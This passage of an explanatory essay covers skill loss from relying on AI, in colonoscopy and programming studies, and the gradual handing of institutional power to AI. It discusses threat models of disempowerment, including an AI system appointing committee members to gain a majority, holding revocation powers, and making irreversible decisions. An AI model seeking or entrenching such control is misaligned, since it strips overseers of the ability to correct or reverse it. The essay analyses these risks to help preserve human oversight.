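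### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether any such loss lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial measured how often they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 millimetres across.

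| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced group's apparent gain in the last phase disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed far fewer colonoscopies in that phase, which raised the group's average.

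The trial found no lasting loss, but it did not measure whether the doctors lost skill and then recovered it, because they used AI throughout the middle phase. The results are also consistent with a moderate loss. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

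Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, think both results could be right. Doctors who use AI on some days might do worse on the days without it, then return to normal after they give it up. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced and the best doctors improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the finding reassuring. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

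### Programmers learning a new tool

The pilots and most of the doctors had learned their skills before they began to rely on automation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI while still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and retrieving records while handling any that were missing. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

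In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who had used AI scored about 50% on the test, and the others scored about 65%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI system's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

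Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |
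| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable programmers who would have scored well anyway.

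Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. It also describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The trial therefore shows what happens when mostly experienced people learn something new. Beginners might learn even less, because they have less knowledge with which to understand the AI's code.

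AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

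### A model of practice and decay

A simple model can show how these losses develop over time. All its numbers are invented. An expert who does all her work unaided has a skill of 100. Each year, everyone keeps 60% of last year's skill and adds up to 40 points through practice:

skill next year = 0.6 × skill this year + 40 × share of the work done unaided

This is the leaky-stock equation in yearly steps. The table compares an expert who delegates everything for one year and then resumes all the work herself, a trainee who practises, and a trainee who lets AI do everything.

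| After | Expert who stops for a year | Trainee who practises | Trainee who delegates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 years | 76 | 64 | 0 |
| 3 years | 86 | 78 | 0 |
| 4 years | 91 | 87 | 0 |

Suppose that catching the AI system's mistakes takes a skill level of 75. The expert falls below that level during her year off and regains it after a year of practice. She would probably need less time, because people tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and the model doesn't account for this. The trainee who delegates everything can't catch mistakes at any point. If she later decided to learn, she would need three years.

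The total amount of work delegated is a poor guide to skill in this model, even for one person. Three experts who each delegate five years' worth of work over a decade could end it with different levels of skill.

| How the expert delegates | Total delegated | Skill after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for five years, then nothing | 5 years of work | 93 |
| Half the work every year | 5 years of work | 50 |
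| Nothing for five years, then everything | 5 years of work | 8 |

A cumulative budget would treat the three experts the same, even though only the one who delegated early in the decade could still catch the AI's mistakes at the end.

### When the last experts retire

The model so far applies to trainees who have someone to teach them. A trainee who misses an adenoma learns from the mistake only if somebody points it out. Suppose that a year of full practice adds 40 points of skill with an expert to correct mistakes, but only 10 without one. Without the expert, skill levels off at 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25, however long the trainee practises.

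Suppose a hospital has ten experts, one of them retires every three years, and every new doctor relies on AI to find adenomas. For nearly thirty years, the hospital can still reverse course by having the remaining experts train the newcomers. After the last expert retires, even doctors who do all the work themselves never get past 25. Patients might notice nothing in the meantime, because the AI would still find the adenomas.

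Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, similarly distinguish skill decay from "never skilling", which means failing to learn the skill at all. They argue from the history of aviation that decay is predictable and reversible if somebody acts on it, and their more fundamental worry is never skilling among younger doctors. Beyond medicine, Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, predicts a slow and irrevocable decline in critical thinking and decision-making as people hand more of their choices to AI, even if the AI acts in their best interests. His argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements of this decline.

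People might be able to recover a skill even after losing all the experts. The first people to do colonoscopies had no one to teach them, and anyone relearning the skill would also have textbooks and recordings. An AI system could teach it too, as the programmers who asked for explanations seem to have found. But if doctors need the skill to check an AI system, learning it from that same system could leave them unable to see the mistakes it tends to make. Doctors could probably relearn the skill from records, but it would take time, and a hospital whose AI system had just failed would need them immediately.

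Some lost skills don't matter. Few people can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone suffers for it. The loss is dangerous when people need the skill to check the AI system, take over when it fails, or hold an institution to account for its decisions.

### Whose practice the AI replaces

A cap on total delegation also counts every delegated hour as equally damaging. In the model, a year of full delegation leaves an expert and a trainee each 40 points less skilled than if they had practiced. But the expert still has a skill of 60 and can recover in a year, whereas the trainee has a skill of 0 and needs three years and a teacher. When an expert delegates a case that a trainee would have watched, the trainee also loses a lesson.

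How people delegate also matters. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had AI write everything scored 39% on average, while those who then asked how the code worked averaged 86%, even though they had delegated about as much of the writing.

The damage also depends on how colleagues divide the unaided work. Suppose AI does half the work of a department with ten doctors. If five doctors always use it and the other five never do, the department keeps five experts while the others lose nearly all their skill. If all ten alternate between using AI and working unaided, each has a skill level of 50 in the model, and nobody can catch the AI's mistakes.

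Real skills may need less practice than that. If doing a quarter of the work unaided were enough to keep a doctor's skill at 100, all ten could alternate and remain experts. The department delegates the same amount of work in all three cases, but it could end up with five experts, none or ten.

The evidence on alternating is mixed. The pilots kept their steering skills with little practice, and *Flying the Needles* recommends moving long-haul crews to short-haul flights more often. But the Polish doctors were already alternating, with 47% of their colonoscopies done without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell, whether because of AI or something else.

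### A minimum of unaided practice

A rule that people must do some of the work themselves fits this evidence better than a cap on total delegation. In the model, an expert who does three quarters of her work unaided settles at a skill of 75 and can keep delegating the rest for her whole career. A lifetime cap of five years' work would force her to stop delegating after twenty years, even though her skill would no longer be falling. It would also let a trainee delegate all her work for her first five years, when she most needs to practise.

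Aviation already sets minimums for practice. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months to fly by instruments, which takes more thought. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying. For medicine, Ong and colleagues propose a quota of cases that doctors handle without AI. They suggest that trainees should perhaps not have access to AI tools in clinical care until they are competent without them.

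Practising without AI produces worse results when the AI system is better than the person. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, a clinic that performed 1,000 colonoscopies a year without AI to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 81 more patients than it would with AI. Simulators and recorded cases could provide some of the practice without putting anyone at risk.

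A minimum would also be hard to enforce. In two early rounds of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% and then 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. They solved this by switching to a platform where they could record participants' screens, but many employees would resent being recorded.

The evidence also doesn't show how much practice is enough. The amount surely differs between steering an aircraft and diagnosing a fault. If the Polish doctors did become less attentive, more hours of the same work might not help. An employer could avoid guessing by regularly testing people without AI and giving more practice to anyone whose results fell. For example, the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already checks the accuracy of its human graders regularly.

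Such tests cover only the people an employer has hired. If AI makes junior staff unnecessary, the remaining experts could all pass each year until retirement while nobody is trained to replace them. A profession that wanted to keep a skill would therefore need a minimum number of trainees as well as a minimum amount of practice for each person.

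## Decision-making power handed to AI in institutions

People could keep all their skills and still lose influence if institutions no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on this possibility. Of the harms that delegation might cause, this one is the most likely to accumulate as carbon dioxide does, because each loss of influence could make the next one harder to resist.

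### Influence that comes from being needed

Economies, cultures and states have always needed people to run, so they have had to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this need gives people more influence over institutions than deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or complaining to an official. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

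In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and firms would produce for whoever still had money. People might live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy. This could happen even if no manager wanted it, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals.

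The early stages of delegation could even look like progress. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic research, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Anyone who used the early data to set a limit on delegation would conclude that delegation did no harm.

Ideas, customs and stories have also depended on people to spread them. Destructive ideologies have therefore tended to disappear when they ruined the communities that believed in them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideologies in circulation without any community to support them. In a milder outcome, humans would be in a position like that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists reach wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

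Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, tend to depend less on their citizens and pay less attention to them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, and a clerk can bend a rule that would ruin somebody. A government that replaced them with obedient machines would remove this informal check on its power.

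### How one loss leads to another

These systems can check each other, but that may not preserve people's influence. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state's payments, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The policy would solve the economic problem by making people rely more on politics just as their political influence was weakening. Kulveit and colleagues add that the links between institutions can harm people as easily as help them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

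Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because each company and government would have its own reasons to continue, and those that held back would fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They argue from mechanisms and historical parallels, and don't measure how much influence people have lost so far.

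*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that existential risk can build up gradually, whereas most writing on the subject, including Ord's, focuses on a single decisive event. In this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken society until a shock it could have survived earlier causes a permanent collapse. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people could lose their influence for good without any crisis.

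A budget is harder to set when collapse also depends on the size of the shock that triggers it. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, each disruption removes one, and a shock causes collapse if it is larger than what remains. Society can absorb 70 disruptions before a shock of size 30, but only 40 before a shock of size 60. A government that knew how often shocks of each size occur could still choose a budget for a given chance of avoiding collapse, as it can choose a carbon budget for a given chance of staying below a warming limit. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could estimate thresholds from risk assessments and past trends and keep revising them, but leaves the values to other research. A budget would also require each disruption to weaken society by the same amount, but her account suggests that their effects vary because they interact.

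### Delegation as a running total

Much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on how work is currently divided between people and machines, not on how that division came about. If machines load 90% of the cargo at a port, dockworkers can't stop much of it by going on strike, whether the machines arrived last year or twenty years ago. If the port gave the work back to people, they would regain their bargaining power. A ceiling on AI's current share of the work would therefore protect that power better than a cap on the total work ever delegated.

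A running total of delegation becomes relevant if past delegation does lasting damage. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how this could happen. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to attract attention make this habit worse. Officials rush from one emergency to the next, careful human deliberation begins to seem too slow, and institutions hand over more decisions. The experts who could have challenged those decisions leave or lose their standing. With fewer people able to object, institutions delegate still more.

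The model measures an institution's capacity to question and change AI decisions. Its main equation, with Sahoo's central estimate of 8%, is:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated)

Another term removes 9% a year when the capacity goes unused. Without that term, the equation behaves almost exactly like a cumulative budget, although Sahoo does not point this out.

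| How the institution delegates | Total delegated | Capacity left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions for 5 years | 5 years of decisions | 66% |
| Half of them for 10 years | 5 years of decisions | 66% |
| A quarter of them for 20 years | 5 years of decisions | 67% |

In the earlier model of individual skill, experts who delegated the same total ended up with very different abilities. In this model, the timing of delegation hardly affects how much capacity an institution keeps. An institution that had to keep at least half of its original capacity could delegate about eight and a half years' worth of decisions in total, whether it did so quickly or slowly.

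The result depends on two features of the equation. The first is that it omits the term for disuse. If people fall out of practice when everything is delegated, an institution that delegates everything for five years keeps only 39% of its capacity, while one that delegates half its decisions for ten years and keeps its people in practice still has 66%. The second, more important feature is that lost capacity never grows back. If an institution instead recovered a fifth of its missing capacity each year by hiring and training people, its capacity would settle at 83% with half its decisions delegated indefinitely and at 71% with all of them delegated, so it would not need a budget to stay above half.

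Sahoo tests three sets of rates. The institution passes the point of no return after 8 to 12 years with the fastest set, 15 to 20 with the central set and 40 to 50 with the slowest. Sahoo treats the same outcome in all three cases as a sign that the finding is robust. But capacity can only fall in Sahoo's equation, so it will eventually reach any threshold, whatever the rates, if delegation continues.

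The evidence for permanent loss is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and calls these sums about 86% and 52% of all federal spending. The federal government spent trillions of dollars in both years, so the percentages cannot be right. Even a real and lasting fall would be little evidence about AI, which made few budget decisions in that period.

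### A committee of five

Voting power offers a cleaner test of whether harm depends on the total delegated, because mathematicians can calculate it exactly. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a voter is decisive. To calculate it, mathematicians consider every order in which the members of a committee could join a proposal one at a time. In each order, one member turns the supporters into a winning majority. A member's power is the share of orders in which she is that member.

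On a committee of five people with one vote each, three votes win. If members join a coalition one at a time, the third to join is decisive. Each member is third in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has 20% of the power.

If one AI system controls two of the five votes and always casts them together, there are in effect four voters, the system and three people. If the system joins first, its two votes are not enough to win. If it joins last, the three people have already won without it. It is decisive when it joins second or third, which happens in half of the possible orders, so it has 50% of the power with 40% of the votes. With three votes, it would win every time.

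The table compares this with a committee on which separate AI systems, which have nothing to do with each other, hold one vote each.

| Votes cast by AI | Power of one system that holds them all | People's combined power against one system | People's combined power if the systems are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
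| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For a single system, power rises in jumps. The third vote adds 50 percentage points and the fourth adds none. A cap would still work, since a committee that wanted humans to keep at least half the power could limit the system to two votes.

In the last column, when AI casts three of the five votes, people have 40% of the power if three different systems cast those votes, but none if one system casts them all. The number of delegated votes alone therefore doesn't determine how much power people keep, so a cap would also have to take account of which systems cast them.

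When AI casts all five of the committee's votes, using a separate system for each vote keeps any one system from holding more than 20% of the power. This protects the committee from the faults of a single system, but it doesn't give any power back to the people who used to sit on it.

Separation also affects how often the committee makes a mistake. Suppose five AI members vote on yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only about 0.9% of cases. If they are always wrong at the same time, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single member. The protection a committee of different AI models provides therefore depends on how alike the models are.

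### How alike different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out other questions because two good models will often agree simply by both being right.

| Source of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
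|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM ranking | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's ranking | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, were more alike than others. But Kim and colleagues also found nearly identical errors in two models with no public connection they knew of, one from Google and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

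More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, replacing one with another may do less to catch the mistakes that remain.

These percentages don't measure how often a committee of models would vote wrongly. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so the committee's errors depend on how often its models are wrong on the same case. Kim and colleagues came closer to an institutional decision by simulating a job market, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. In one version, up to 20 firms assessed the same applicants for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter.

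If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% of applicants got none, which is far fewer than with a single model but still far more than with random ranking. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models were right to agree on rejecting them.

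Agreement on an answer marked wrong can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models and found 160 test questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Some of these questions turned out to be faulty, so there was a good reason for the models' agreement on them.

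A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it, so a user could not have spotted the error by looking for hesitation. The sample is tiny, however, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

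These studies place current models somewhere between one system and many independent ones. Nobody yet knows where on that range they would fall when they plan a budget or decide a planning dispute, because the largest studies use exam questions and institutional decisions rarely have a known correct answer. Their position could also change with each new generation of models, so a cap that depended on it would need frequent revision.

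### Position and order

The committee example gives every vote the same weight, but in real institutions some powers control others. Suppose a five-person committee has one vacancy a year and asks an AI system to choose each new member. If the system chooses candidates who follow its advice, it will control a majority after three decisions without casting a vote. If another AI system decided 10,000 applications for parking permits, a count of delegated decisions would make it look far more worrying, even though those decisions give it no control over who holds power.

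A regulator could try to give extra weight to the powers to appoint people, audit work and revoke authority, perhaps by counting one appointment as several thousand permits. But no fixed weight would work for the power to revoke, because the harm from handing it over grows with everything else the institution delegates. If the institution has delegated nothing else, handing over that power does no harm, because there is nothing to take back.

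The order in which powers are handed over matters for the same reason. A ministry might hand 100 powers to an AI system, one each month, including the power to revoke the other 99. If officials discover a serious fault after 50 months, the system will hold 50 powers whatever the order. They can take back all 50 if they were leaving the power of revocation until last, but if they handed it over first, they can take back nothing without the system's cooperation.

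Countries may differ in a similar way. Norway earns a lot from oil yet remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Unlike some other oil producers, it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. If the comparison carries over, a state that secured its citizens' rights before it came to depend on taxes from AI companies would be safer than one that tried to do so later.

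One answer is to reserve certain powers for humans, however little AI does elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that regulators require human oversight of critical decisions. Sahoo would leave some important choices to human deliberation even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. Unlike a budget, a list of reserved powers doesn't require anyone to add up units of delegation.

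It does require people to use the powers they keep. A minister might sign every law in person, and so formally delegate nothing, yet still rely on AI to propose each law, draft it and explain what existing law permits.

### When delegation leaves people in charge

Employers and voters routinely delegate decisions without losing influence, although the argument so far has assumed that people lose whatever influence they hand over. A homeowner who hires an architect has more control over how her house turns out than one who draws the plans herself, as long as the architect listens. An AI system that faithfully served its user could likewise give more influence to people who now have little. A resident with two jobs has no time to read the town's budget, but her AI system could read it, find the cut that would close her library and draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend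 developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep pace with AI in business and government.

Their main reply is that faithful service to each user doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. The developer's system is as faithful as the resident's, and the developer can afford a better one. Companies that use obedient AI to lobby, advertise and cut wages may together produce a society that hardly anyone would have chosen. Sahoo adds that people's values change. An institution that built today's priorities into its AI systems might find by 2050 that few citizens shared them and nobody knew how to change them. These replies show that loyal AI is not enough to prevent disempowerment, but not that delegating to it causes disempowerment. For the resident and her library, delegating would probably do the opposite.

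Some delegation also makes institutions easier to control. Suppose a city signs 10,000 contracts a year, of which 50 are corrupt. Its auditors can read only 200, so even if they recognize every corrupt contract they read, they will find one a year on average. An AI system that reads all 10,000 and notices 60% of the corrupt ones will find 30. A cumulative budget would count the 10,000 additional delegated tasks as harm, even though they give citizens a good deal more control over the city's spending.

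The benefit could shrink if AI also wrote the contracts. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Auditors could measure this effect by reading a random sample of contracts themselves. Sahoo also worries that a formal system for objecting to AI decisions could make those decisions seem legitimate even if other AI systems reviewed the objections and hardly any succeeded.

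The most direct challenge comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

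They distinguish how much influence people have at a given moment from how likely people are to avoid losing it permanently. For example, AI might make 80% of the government's decisions in one country, where parliament reviews the system every four years and has twice replaced it. In a second country, AI might make only 30% of the decisions, but a single company holds all the records and no one else could run the service. People in the second country have more influence over daily decisions but are in greater danger of permanent disempowerment.

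Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument can accept this definition and still doubt that the means of restoration will last. A parliament may keep the legal right to switch off a system after it has lost the practical ability. If AI runs hospitals, courts and tax collection, people could die when it is switched off, and officials may have lost the skill to take over. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a country that took back its decisions alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect national limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

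Restoration might also come too late for many people. A generation that spent forty years with no say over its government would have suffered a serious loss, even if its grandchildren recovered the power to decide. This is compatible with Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, which covers only losses that threaten humanity's whole future. But a government would also want to prevent shorter losses, and to do that it would have to track how much influence people have today as well.

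### Measuring the way back

If delegation is tolerable as long as people can reverse it, a government could protect their ability to reverse it instead of limiting delegated decisions. It could require, for example, that people be able to take over any essential service within 30 days. An agency that met this requirement could delegate as much as it liked.

Most of the measures that researchers have proposed track how much influence people have handed to AI, not whether they could take it back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They list the location of any tipping point as an open research question.

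Some of Sahoo's indicators come closer. They include how long experts stay in jobs concerned with prevention, whether agencies can coordinate without AI, how much longer people take to decide than AI takes to make a recommendation, and how often people challenge its recommendations. A drop in challenges would be ambiguous, because people might have given up or the recommendations might have improved. An agency could tell the difference by planting a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its staff reject.

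Agencies could also measure reversibility directly by testing how well they work without AI. A benefits office could switch off its AI system for a week every year and record how many claims its staff processed, how many errors they made and what the exercise cost. If staff handled 90% of the normal workload in the first year, 60% in the fifth and 20% in the tenth, the office would have strong evidence that it was losing the ability to return to human decision-making, even if it still had the legal right to do so. The exercise would also keep some staff in practice. However, claimants would wait longer that week, and an emergency service could not safely run the same test unless its human team worked alongside the AI system.

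Testing each agency separately would overstate a whole country's ability to replace its AI systems, because models that seem independent can share faults and fail together. Suppose ten agencies each need 200 extra workers to replace their AI systems, and all of them rely on the same pool of 200 trained people. Each agency would pass its own test. But if all ten use models with the same fault and have to withdraw them in the same month, they will need 2,000 workers and have only 200. A national minimum would therefore have to cover a joint failure, which would be much more expensive to prepare for than ten separate ones.

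That expense is the main practical weakness of the approach. A country would have to pay for staff, training and duplicate records that it hoped never to use, and politicians looking for savings would find these easy to cut. Sahoo accepts permanent inefficiency in order to keep people in control, and proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

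Taking back authority also does not undo what an AI system has already decided. If a town lets an AI system manage its property and the system sells the reservoir, the council can revoke its authority the next day, but the town will no longer own the reservoir. Officials can reopen a rejected benefit claim, but they may be unable to remedy a demolition or a family's deportation. An institution could therefore pass every test of its ability to resume control and still accumulate irreversible consequences. Preventing that requires limits on irreversible decisions, whether AI or a person makes them.
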